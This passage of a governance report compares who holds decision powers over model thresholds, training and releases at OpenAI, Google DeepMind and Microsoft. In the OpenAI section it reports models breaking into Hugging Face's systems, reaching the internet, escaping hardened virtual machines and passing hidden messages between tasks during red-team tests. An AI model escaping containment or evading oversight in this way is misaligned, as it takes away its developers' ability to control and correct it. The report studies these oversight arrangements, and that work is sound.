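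The chief executive or designee also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed, and OpenAI expects that post to rotate. The advisers are in a fairly weak position because the person they advise can replace them within a year. In the framework, OpenAI also asks them to keep their recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

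The SAG also cannot block a release by withholding its advice. Appendix B states that the SAG cannot "filibuster" and allows the chief executive to decide without its participation. This prevents a slow or divided group from delaying a decision indefinitely, but it also permits a release without the SAG's recommendation. The main text makes the SAG responsible for assessing the safeguards for each deployment, which suggests that it should normally have the chance to do so, though the chief executive's decision would be valid without that assessment.

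Urgent cases follow the same lines of authority. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to fast-track a report, and the SAG's chair should coordinate with the chief executive or designee on any immediate response. The fast-track clause does not mention the SSC, so the directors might hear about an urgent decision only after it takes effect.

OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, so they could learn that the chief executive had gone against the group's advice. For major deployments, OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasons for the decision, but not the SAG's recommendation.

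### What the SAG settles itself

The SAG does more than advise. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the "final determination". It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and which OpenAI uses to set its thresholds. It also determines whether a model has reached a threshold.

If a model's automated test results stay below the levels OpenAI set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action, which could spare the model further scrutiny. The section on thresholds does not require the chief executive to confirm this finding, but Appendix B gives the chief executive all final decisions. The two provisions are consistent if the SAG's finding stands unless the chief executive overrides it. The framework does not rule out the chief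 executive overriding a finding that a model had reached a threshold, though that would be an extraordinary step.

The framework also covers agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) that only OpenAI's own staff use, if they represent a substantial increase in capability. The chief executive or a designee therefore decides whether to deploy such agents internally. The framework is much less specific about other internal uses.

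### The board's right to reverse

Appendix B gives the SSC and the full board different powers. The committee "will be given visibility into processes", and it can review decisions and require information from the chief executive as needed for its oversight role. The full board can "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" "where necessary", which places it at "able to reverse" on the five-grade scale.

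OpenAI's directors can overturn decisions, but no clause requires anyone to notify them of a particular release before it happens. Visibility into "processes" could mean a briefing on every major model, or a general description of how the SAG works. Anthropic's directors are in almost the opposite position, since they hear promptly about decisions that they have no stated power to overturn.

The OpenAI board's right to reverse decisions also covers some that Anthropic's board makes itself, such as changes to the safety framework. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews any proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation, which then follows "the standard decision-making process". The chief executive or designee can therefore change the rules, including the thresholds and the clause on the chief executive's own authority, unless the board steps in.

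OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are stricter than those Anthropic attaches to marginal risk analysis. But Anthropic sometimes needs approval from its directors and trustees for such a decision, whereas at OpenAI the chief executive makes it.

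### What changed from the December 2023 version

Version 2 kept the basic arrangement of the original December 2023 framework, in which the SAG advised, the chief executive or a designee decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Its change log describes the governance changes as a clarification, but some of them go further than that.

The largest change concerns what the directors receive. In 2023 OpenAI said that the SAG would send its reports to the leadership and the board at the same time, and the directors were to receive suitable documentation without having to ask. Under version 2, the SAG's recommendations go to the chief executive, while the SSC has "visibility" and may require reports, though it first has to know that there is something to ask about.

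The directors also lost a stated right to call for an audit. Under the 2023 version, qualified outsiders would audit the evaluations at intervals set by the SAG or at the request of the leadership or the board. Under version 2, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it believes a deployment warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible.

The chief executive's discretion grew as well. Under the original framework, which rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, OpenAI could release a model only if the rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower. Version 2 dropped the two lower ratings, and the test is now whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed, and it changed the test so that it could examine how well each safeguard worked. That is probably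 a better way to study safeguards. But replacing a fixed limit with "sufficiently" leaves room for judgement, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) confirms that leadership makes the final decision.

### What the legal framework adds

OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, leaves this arrangement in place, because its reference to Appendix B leads back to the chief executive.

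Another group of directors, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk in the European Union. OpenAI gives these directors no stated power to approve or halt a release under the framework, and does not require anyone to report individual decisions to them. Their grade is therefore "informed afterwards". They may have further powers under company law, as directors of the company that is responsible for compliance with the EU Code of Practice.

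The document also sets out how it can be changed. The SAG, several named officers or the executive leadership can propose an update, and the legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the framework needs. Material updates then go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", wording that does not require either body's consent. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so the public may learn of a change after it takes effect.

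If OpenAI accepts a model's systemic risks, it must document why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. The SAG's recommendations inform this document. The chief executive can disagree with the SAG, but OpenAI must still document its reasons for accepting the risks.

The officers who may propose updates include the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness, and the company has reorganised the teams around both jobs. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety with research under a new vice president. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had also disbanded its preparedness team that month, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Identifying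 the person who holds a power therefore requires checking who has the job now and whether the job still exists in the form the framework relies on.

### Whether the Safety and Security Committee has the last word

Press reports in September 2026 said that the SSC had final authority over releases and had cleared Astra. The Preparedness Framework, however, gives the release decision to the chief executive. The two accounts are based on different documents, and each is partly right.

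The committee's strongest power dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI had been a commercial company controlled by a non-profit, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. The restructuring turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove those directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charitable assets, and both agreed, on certain terms, not to oppose the plan.

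Under Delaware's terms, the SSC remains a committee of the Foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, was not to sit on the commercial company's board, but California's memorandum of understanding allows him to observe the board's meetings. This gives the committee a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's reports.

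The agreements let the SSC stop a release itself, whereas under Appendix B it can investigate a decision but only the board can reverse it. This power is also more secure than one granted by a voluntary framework, which the chief executive can amend. OpenAI could hardly take it away without answering to the two attorneys general.

However, if the SSC took no action on a model, the chief executive's approval would be enough to release it. The chief executive is therefore the final decision-maker, although the SSC can step in and halt a release. The SSC has "final authority" only in the sense that management cannot lawfully ignore its order to stop.

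The report that the committee "cleared" Astra most likely means that the committee reviewed the planned release and chose not to halt it. OpenAI may make a practice of asking the SSC before every major launch. If so, the committee has more influence than the documents guarantee, but the company could end the practice without changing the framework or the agreements.

| Power | Who holds it | Source |
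|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse a release | Chief executive or designee | Preparedness Framework, Appendix B |
| Review decisions and require information | SSC | Preparedness Framework, Appendix B |
| Reverse a decision or order another course | Board | Preparedness Framework, Appendix B |
| Require safety measures or halt a release | SSC | October 2025 terms with the attorneys general |
| Oversee systemic risk in the EU | Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Frontier Governance Framework |

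The table no longer makes clear which board "the OpenAI Board of Directors" is. In April 2025, the phrase could only mean the non-profit's board. The Foundation and the commercial company now have separate boards, but Appendix B still refers to a single board. The natural reading is the Foundation's board, because the SSC belongs to it.

### Vetoes over training runs

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework deals mostly with releases. It applies to training mainly if a model has reached Critical capability or OpenAI forecasts that it will. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not name anyone to order or end the halt, so the chief executive makes both decisions under the general rule.

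The guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 would involve more people, and earlier. They call for a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run. The safety case should cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the model during the run.

Another staff member then writes a dissent. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, this person looks for holes in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its requirement for separate internal critics in 2026.

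A group of senior leaders then reviews the safety case. The group includes the head or a vice president of research, the safety lead and the chief scientist. Any member can veto the run, so the research side cannot outvote the safety lead. The SSC should also have access to the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check its claims.

IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that a run should pause automatically, without anyone having to decide, if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set period. The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. That would give them a reason to take the safety case seriously, though a research leader's reviews presumably also reward progress on the model.

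The vetoes are only partly in force. OpenAI calls the document "initial guidelines" and says it is already putting the recommendations into practice but expects them to change. Until it publishes the planned framework that would codify them, outsiders cannot tell which runs need a safety case or whether a reviewer has already vetoed a run.

It is also unclear whether the chief executive can overrule a veto. If "veto" has its ordinary meaning, a run cannot go ahead until the reviewer withdraws the objection, even if the chief executive wants it to. But Appendix B still gives the chief executive all final decisions under the Preparedness Framework, and the guidelines have not amended it. For a run that the framework covers, the safer reading is that a veto stops the run unless the chief executive overrules it.

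Even on that reading, the vetoes would change a good deal. One objection would stop a run, and the chief executive would have to overrule a senior colleague to restart it, whereas without the vetoes a run continues until somebody persuades the chief executive to stop it. If the SSC can read the safety case and the dissent, its members could find out what happened.

The reviewers' lack of independence is a more serious weakness. At least two of the three named roles are in research. The research leader may be responsible for the run under review, and the merger that Stan reported may have put the safety lead in the same part of the company. All three reviewers presumably depend on the chief executive for their jobs. Someone who reported to the SSC instead would find it easier to use a veto against the company's commercial plans.

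The written dissents depend on staff feeling free to object. In October 2026, three safety and alignment employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information or knowingly going beyond the company's rules, and they warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. The letter gives only one side of a dispute, but if staff are afraid to speak, their dissents may be milder than the guidelines intend.

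The three addressed those bodies because they believed the bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". That is accurate for the SSC and the SAG, but neither of OpenAI's frameworks mentions the Mission Advisory Council, so any authority it has over a model must come from elsewhere.

### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, describes a wider system that covers a model from training to public release. The system has three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves from one to the next. Containment is the main protection during research. During internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Before external deployment, the company adds protections against misuse by large numbers of customers.

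These reviews fill a gap in the Preparedness Framework, which is vague about most internal uses. A model should no longer move from a research experiment to everyday use by staff without someone examining it. For a system that the framework covers, the chief executive or a designee still makes the final decision under the general rule. The reviews therefore require decisions more often, without clearly changing who makes them.

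OpenAI has also automated some urgent decisions during research. It now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a halt, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. An automatic stop removes the temptation to let a valuable run continue, but someone still has to decide when it is safe to restart, and that is now the more important decision.

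The table applies the seven questions to OpenAI. Every row includes the board's power to reverse decisions because Appendix B does not limit that power to decisions about releases.

| Decision | Who decides | Foundation board and SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | SAG, unless the chief executive overrides it | Board able to reverse |
| Safeguards adequate | Chief executive or designee, after the SAG's assessment | Board able to reverse |
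| Residual risk acceptable | Chief executive or designee | Board able to reverse |
| Training continues | Chief executive or designee; the September guidelines add vetoes for senior leaders | Board able to reverse |
| Internal deployment | Chief executive or designee, for systems the framework covers | Board able to reverse |
| Release | Chief executive or designee | Board able to reverse; SSC able to halt |
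| Change to the framework | Chief executive or designee, on the SAG's recommendation | Board able to reverse |

### Who formally decided on Astra and the pauses

Between August and October 2026, OpenAI had to make several of these decisions. It announced them in the company's name, so the framework is the best guide to who was formally responsible.

During testing, an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a different model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, gives both as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and expanded its monitoring. Its largest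 planned training run "remains on hold", according to a company statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

The framework did not clearly require that pause. It calls for extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical, but it requires a halt only once the model has reached that level. In mid-August, OpenAI thought only that Astra might have reached it. The pause was therefore discretionary, and formally the chief executive's decision. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained publicly that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. His public role is not evidence that he ordered the pause, and the guidelines that would give the chief scientist a veto came out six weeks later.

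Under the framework, the 1 September finding that Astra had reached the Critical threshold was the SAG's to make, subject to the chief executive. The finding also required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI set out the safeguards it required when it announced the finding, while it was still rewriting the framework.

The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, so whoever approves the standard also decides when development may continue. Version 2 has no separate procedure for approving it. If OpenAI followed its ordinary rules, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the chief executive or designee accepted it. The board could have reversed the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee could have halted the later release.

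OpenAI paused again within three weeks, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The safety-case guidelines came out during this pause, so the restart may have been one of the first decisions subject to the new vetoes.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, of 23 October, describes the work that accompanied the return to training. OpenAI moved its models to an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the barriers around it. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines (software that isolates one program from the rest of a computer), reach the internet by new routes, and pass messages between tasks meant to be separate. Somebody had to judge that the repaired barriers were good enough to resume training. If the guidelines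 already applied, each reviewing leader could have refused. Otherwise, the chief executive alone made the decision, which the board could reverse.

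## Google DeepMind: review councils and governance bodies

The safety framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research unit, does not name a final decision-maker. Before Google releases a model that has reached a capability threshold, an unspecified "appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable. In a separate report, Google states that a group called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, but does not list the forum's members.

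An earlier version of the framework named three councils, but only as examples of bodies that might approve one step in the process. Google removed the names in September 2025. The framework has never given a role to the head of Google DeepMind, the chief executive of Google or the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### The rule in version 3.1

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, dated 17 April 2026, was still the latest version the company listed in late July 2026. Readers examining a more recent release may need to check for a newer version.

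Google's main capability thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers CBRN threats, and the other applies when a model is aware enough of its situation and able enough to evade basic oversight that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

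Staff test each new frontier model before its first external release. If the results reach an alert threshold, set slightly below a critical level, Google assesses how close the model is to that level and draws up a response plan. For a model that has reached an alert threshold or a critical level, staff develop safeguards and assess the residual risk. At a critical level, they must also write a safety case. The material then goes to the governance function, and an external release can "take place only after" it determines that the residual risk is acceptable.

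The governance function decides whether a model is released, and the model stays unreleased if the function refuses or never meets. The framework treats safeguards as adequate once they have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level, and the function also decides whether they have.

However, the function only has to rule on models that have reached a threshold, and the framework does not specify who decides whether a model has reached one. If a model is below every threshold, Google deems it acceptable without further review. Google repeats the full assessment for a new version of an existing model only if the version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

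Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) left less to judgement about when to test models. Google aimed to test them each time their effective compute, a measure of the computing power behind them, grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Once the governance function receives a model, it has wide discretion. It may consider whether a competitor's public model is equally capable and less well protected, which is a form of marginal risk analysis. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google requires no special procedure for using this argument.

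Google can also accept weaker security for a model than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The framework does not identify who makes that judgement, but the governance function would still have to accept the residual risk before the release.

### The Launch Review forum

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), its annual report on its responsible AI work, contains the clearest public statement about who approves a release. Model launches go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". The passage does not identify the forum's members or chair, its voting rule, or who can overrule it.

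A year earlier, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) instead attributed the decision to executives with expertise in responsible AI, who assessed the test results, safeguards and risks "before making a launch decision". The forum may consist of the same executives, but neither report establishes that.

The framework does not mention the forum, so the relationship between them is also unclear. The forum may be the "appropriate governance function" under another name. Or another body may accept the residual risk before the forum approves the launch as a whole, in which case either could stop a release. On both readings, the forum is the best candidate for final decision-maker, since neither document requires anyone to confirm its approval.

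That conclusion is less secure than the equivalent one for Anthropic or OpenAI, because it depends on one sentence in a report about company practice. Google could give the forum's job to someone else without changing the framework.

### How the councils' names came and went

Version 1.0, published in May 2024, named no reviewing body. Google wrote that "we" would draw up a response plan when a model reached the test thresholds. If safeguards were not ready in time, Google would pause deployment or development, or take other steps to ensure no model with critical capabilities was released without them.

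Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025), when a model reached an alert threshold, the response plan would need review and approval by "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The three councils were examples, so Google could presumably have used another body, and "and/or" meant that one council might be enough.

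The clause covered the plan for dealing with a model that was nearing a threshold, not the decision to release it. A separate clause required "the appropriate corporate governance body" to find the safety case adequate before the model became generally available, but gave no examples of such a body. The text of version 2.0 never gave the three councils control over releases, although it is easy to read it that way.

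Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025) removed the names. It also dropped the requirement that someone approve response plans, the AGI Safety Council's periodic review of how Google was implementing the framework, and the explicit option of putting a model on hold. It changed the "corporate governance body" that judged safety cases to a "governance function", a looser term that could mean a committee, a department or a single manager.

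However, version 3.0 extended the review to all external deployments and some internal ones. Version 2.0 required it only before general availability, so Google could have released a model to selected customers without it.

Version 3.1 kept that wider scope but added an exception for low-risk releases, such as giving a few trusted testers access. Google may skip the full capability assessment for these releases if the governance function determines that the risk would be acceptable even with a model that had reached a threshold.

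| Version | Who approves the response plan | Who judges the safeguards | When that judgement is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Nobody named | Nobody named | No review by a governance body |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", with three councils as examples | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | Before general availability |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Nobody named | "The appropriate governance function" | Before external deployment and some large-scale internal deployment |
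| 3.1 (April 2026) | Nobody named | "The appropriate governance function" | Before external deployment and some high-risk internal deployment |

### What the councils do

The Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group, evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's published AI Principles and advises research and product teams. Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page.

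Google (2025) described the council more grandly, as Google DeepMind's "governance body", in an April submission to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects reports from AI developers. The council reviews early ethics and safety assessments while a model is in development, then later test results, and its decisions "inform releases". That wording makes its decisions an input to someone else's decision about release. The council may have settled some safety questions itself, but the submission does not give it the final say over a launch.

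Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, leads its AGI Safety Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. The council analyses the extreme risks such systems could pose and makes "recommendations on safety measures" (Google DeepMind, 2025). This wording suggests that the council is advisory. Version 2.0 of the framework suggested that the council might approve response plans, the only approval role suggested for it in any version.

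Version 2.0 does not describe the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Its name suggests that it covers all of Google, which would place it outside Google DeepMind's management. That could make it more independent of the people building the models, but outsiders can't tell unless Google publishes the council's membership and reporting line.

Even for the two DeepMind councils, these accounts name only the leaders and do not specify who appoints the other members or to whom the councils report. Ibrahim and King are executives of the unit whose models they review, so the Responsibility and Safety Council is a management body, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

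The councils may still have their role even though the framework no longer names them. King co-wrote the announcement of version 3.0, the version that stopped mentioning the council she co-chairs. The Responsibility and Safety Council may well still judge safety cases as the "appropriate governance function", but Google is no longer committed to using it.

### Internal deployment

Google can use a model internally without the governance function's approval, even after the model reaches a critical level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. For these thresholds, the framework requires approval only before external deployment. Google's reason is that its existing staff controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with the risk of an employee misusing the model.

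The rule is stricter for models that can accelerate AI research or might undermine human control, because these can cause harm without leaving the company. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models at the AI research thresholds. Under version 3.1, the test is whether the internal deployment is "high-risk", meaning that it could enable a severe threat scenario. Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research.

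The new test fits the danger better in some respects, because a few researchers could use a model in a very risky way that a test based on scale might have missed. But classifying a use as high-risk takes more judgement than counting users, and the framework does not specify who makes that judgement. If a research team classified its own work as ordinary, the governance function might never hear of it. Google DeepMind does commit to periodically assessing the misalignment risk from any model that reaches the stealth and situational awareness threshold, taking high-risk internal uses into account. These assessments could expose a mistaken classification, though perhaps only after the use had begun.

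Continued training needs even less approval. A model at a critical level may stay in development if its weights have the recommended security or if Google otherwise judges the security adequate. The governance function has no stated role in that judgment.

### Google DeepMind's head and Alphabet's board

The framework does not mention the most senior executives, so it did not need amending when Google DeepMind changed leaders in August 2026. Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind as a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, describes Hassabis's new role as advising on models, research and strategy, and does not mention a power to approve releases.

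Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app. If the Launch Review forum answers to him, the person responsible for releasing Gemini models also has authority over the people who can hold back a release. This conflict of interest would be greater when the company is in a hurry. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the reorganisation followed model delays and a series of prominent departures. Pichai told staff that Google had to "continue to move fast".

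Google describes its AGI Futures Council as made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. The council offers "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks, including technical safety. Google does not describe it as having a role in decisions about particular models.

The framework also requires "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review each updated version. It does not require their approval or specify whether they include Alphabet's board or one of its committees. The board keeps its ordinary legal powers over management, subject to the founders' majority of shareholder votes, but its grade is "not mentioned" for all seven decisions.

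| Decision | Who decides | Alphabet's board |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | Nobody named | Not mentioned |
| Safeguards adequate | Unnamed governance function, before the deployments the framework covers | Not mentioned |
| Residual risk acceptable | Unnamed governance function, before the deployments the framework covers | Not mentioned |
| Training continues | Nobody named | Not mentioned |
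| Internal deployment | Unnamed governance function for some high-risk uses; otherwise nobody named | Not mentioned |
| Release | Launch Review forum, according to the *Progress Report*; the governance function must first accept the risk if the model has reached a threshold | Not mentioned |
| Change to the framework | Nobody named (unnamed governance bodies review it) | Not mentioned |

### Whether it matters that the body has no name

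Outsiders can learn little about the decision to deploy Gemini 3 from Google's account of it. The company published a safety report with the model, and its *Progress Report* describes that document as explaining "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". Google names several of the outside organisations that assessed the model, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, but the *Progress Report* identifies the decision-maker only as "we". To fill that gap, a Gemini safety report or model card (a short public document describing a model) would have to name the approving body and give the date of the decision.

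Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 explains why the councils' names disappeared. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures. That may be true, as staff could have a precise internal chart.

Google may have kept the wording general for practical reasons. Large companies reorganise often, so a framework that named a committee could be out of date within months. The word "appropriate" also lets Google send a minor release to a junior group and a dangerous one to senior executives. But Google could have kept this flexibility and still published a list of the current bodies, updating it whenever they changed.

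*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI team member writing in a personal capacity, welcomes most of the April update but calls its governance section thin. The author objects that readers cannot learn from it who makes each decision, how staff should escalate a concern, whether anyone has the power to stop a release or how Google settles disputes between its own teams.

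These omissions make the central rule hard to enforce from outside. If Google had promised that the Responsibility and Safety Council would approve every safety case, a release without the council's approval would be a clear breach, and a former employee or a leaked document could reveal it. As the rule stands, almost any group inside Google could count as the appropriate one. Outsiders also cannot check whether the people who accepted the risk had a stake in the launch.

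The vagueness may also have legal consequences. According to the GovAI commentary, Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, does not appear to have written a separate compliance framework. If Google relies on version 3.1 to comply with California's SB 53, it is legally bound by the rule that the governance function must accept the risk before release. A regulator investigating a release would then first have to ask Google which body served as the governance function.

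## Microsoft and Amazon: executives who approve deployment

At Microsoft and Amazon, senior executives approve the release of a model with dangerous capabilities, but neither company's framework identifies them precisely. Microsoft gives the final decision to the "Executive Officers" responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. At Amazon, "senior leadership" must approve the safeguards. The test results go to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president whose team built the model.

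Microsoft's board has general oversight of the framework. Amazon's governance rules do not mention its board or its chief executive.

### Microsoft's framework

The current version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2026. OpenAI later gave its own legal document the same title, but under that document the final decision rests with OpenAI's chief executive.

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary framework and a separate one for legal compliance, but Microsoft seems to use a single document for both. Microsoft revised its framework after the EU Code of Practice and two state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were final. The framework's first tests now apply to any model covered by the frontier rules in such laws. If Microsoft also publishes this framework under SB 53, it is legally required to follow it, including the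 clause on who approves a release.

### How a Microsoft model gets its risk rating

Microsoft first screens models with what it calls a leading indicator assessment. The assessment measures general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, on benchmarks where the best models typically score below 70%. Microsoft runs it during pre-training (the first and longest stage of training), when pre-training ends, after the later stages of training and before deployment, and repeats it at least every six months.

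A model that shows frontier abilities then goes through a deeper assessment. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do and rate it low, medium, high or critical for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. In 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list, but it has not yet set thresholds for either and is still working out how to test for them and how much risk to accept.

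The framework does not name the person or team that gives the rating. Its only rule about independence is that experts from outside the development team decide whether to involve qualified outsiders in the testing, which is a less consequential decision than the rating. A model rated low or medium can go ahead under Microsoft's ordinary responsible AI rules, which the company re-engineered in 2025–2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. A high or critical rating requires further review and stronger safeguards.

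The raters may also consider how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including other developers' downloadable models. At Microsoft, this marginal risk analysis can lower a model's rating, which could keep the model from reaching an executive. At Anthropic, heavy reliance on it brings in the board and the trustees.

Whether it would do so depends on an ambiguity in the framework. Under the governance section, the executives receive the ratings from before and after Microsoft adds safeguards, which could mean the ratings for every model that had a deeper assessment. But the threshold tables permit deployment of low-rated and medium-rated models without mentioning further review. If those models need no further review, the executives decide only on models that somebody else has already rated high or critical.

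### The Executive Officers and their delegates

The executives receive the ratings with a recommendation to deploy. Whoever writes the recommendation must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy deployment. The framework does not identify who writes the recommendation.

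The Executive Officers or their delegates then make "the final decision on whether to approve the recommendation", and nobody else has to confirm their approval. They must also assess whether the recommendation was a good-faith attempt to find the model's full capabilities and reduce its risks, which makes them partly responsible for the quality of the testing.

Microsoft's executives face a limit on their discretion that OpenAI's chief executive no longer faces. After Microsoft applies safeguards, it evaluates the model again, and the executives cannot properly approve it unless the new rating is low or medium, however valuable the model is. This limit is only as reliable as the rating, though, and the people who give the first and second ratings are anonymous.

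Microsoft does not define "Executive Officers". In American securities law, the term covers a company's president, the vice presidents in charge of its main divisions or functions, and anyone else who makes policy for the whole company. If Microsoft uses it that way, the officers are very senior. The plural suggests at least two people, but the framework does not specify how many, require them to agree, or provide a rule for resolving disagreements.

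The more serious uncertainty is about delegation. The framework adds "(or their delegates)" every time it mentions the officers, so a delegate can receive the documents, judge whether the testing was honest and give the final approval. It sets no minimum rank for delegates, does not exclude people who work on the model or the product, and does not require delegates to tell the officers what happened. It also does not address whether a delegate may pass the decision on again. Under this wording, a middle manager could validly approve a model that was rated critical before safeguards.

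That seems unlikely in practice. Microsoft may have an internal rule that reserves decisions on such models for the officers, and delegation is sensible for a company that releases many models of modest ability. But the clause makes no exception for models rated critical. Microsoft could keep most of the convenience by letting delegates approve only the other models. It left the clause unchanged from the February 2025 version when it revised the rest of the document.

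### Internal audit, the board and changes to the rules

One sentence in Microsoft's framework places it under the company's broader corporate governance procedures, "including independent internal audit and board oversight".

Internal auditors check whether staff followed the company's procedures, usually after the event. In large companies they commonly report to a committee of directors. They could discover, for instance, that a delegate had approved a model without seeing the second rating. The framework does not give them the power to delay a release or require anyone to tell the directors about a particular model, so the board's grade is "informed afterwards" for all seven decisions.

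The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews every update to the framework before Microsoft adopts it. The framework does not require this officer's approval, so the review may be only advisory, and it does not assign anyone else to adopt updates. The 2026 version requires Microsoft to publish material changes within 30 days of adoption, whereas in the 2025 version Microsoft promised prompt publication only "where appropriate". Microsoft must now discuss possible improvements at least every twelve months, instead of every six.

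| Decision at Microsoft | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Threshold reached | Nobody named |
| Safeguards adequate | Executive Officers or delegates, in approving the recommendation |
| Residual risk acceptable | Executive Officers or delegates |
| Training continues | Nobody named |
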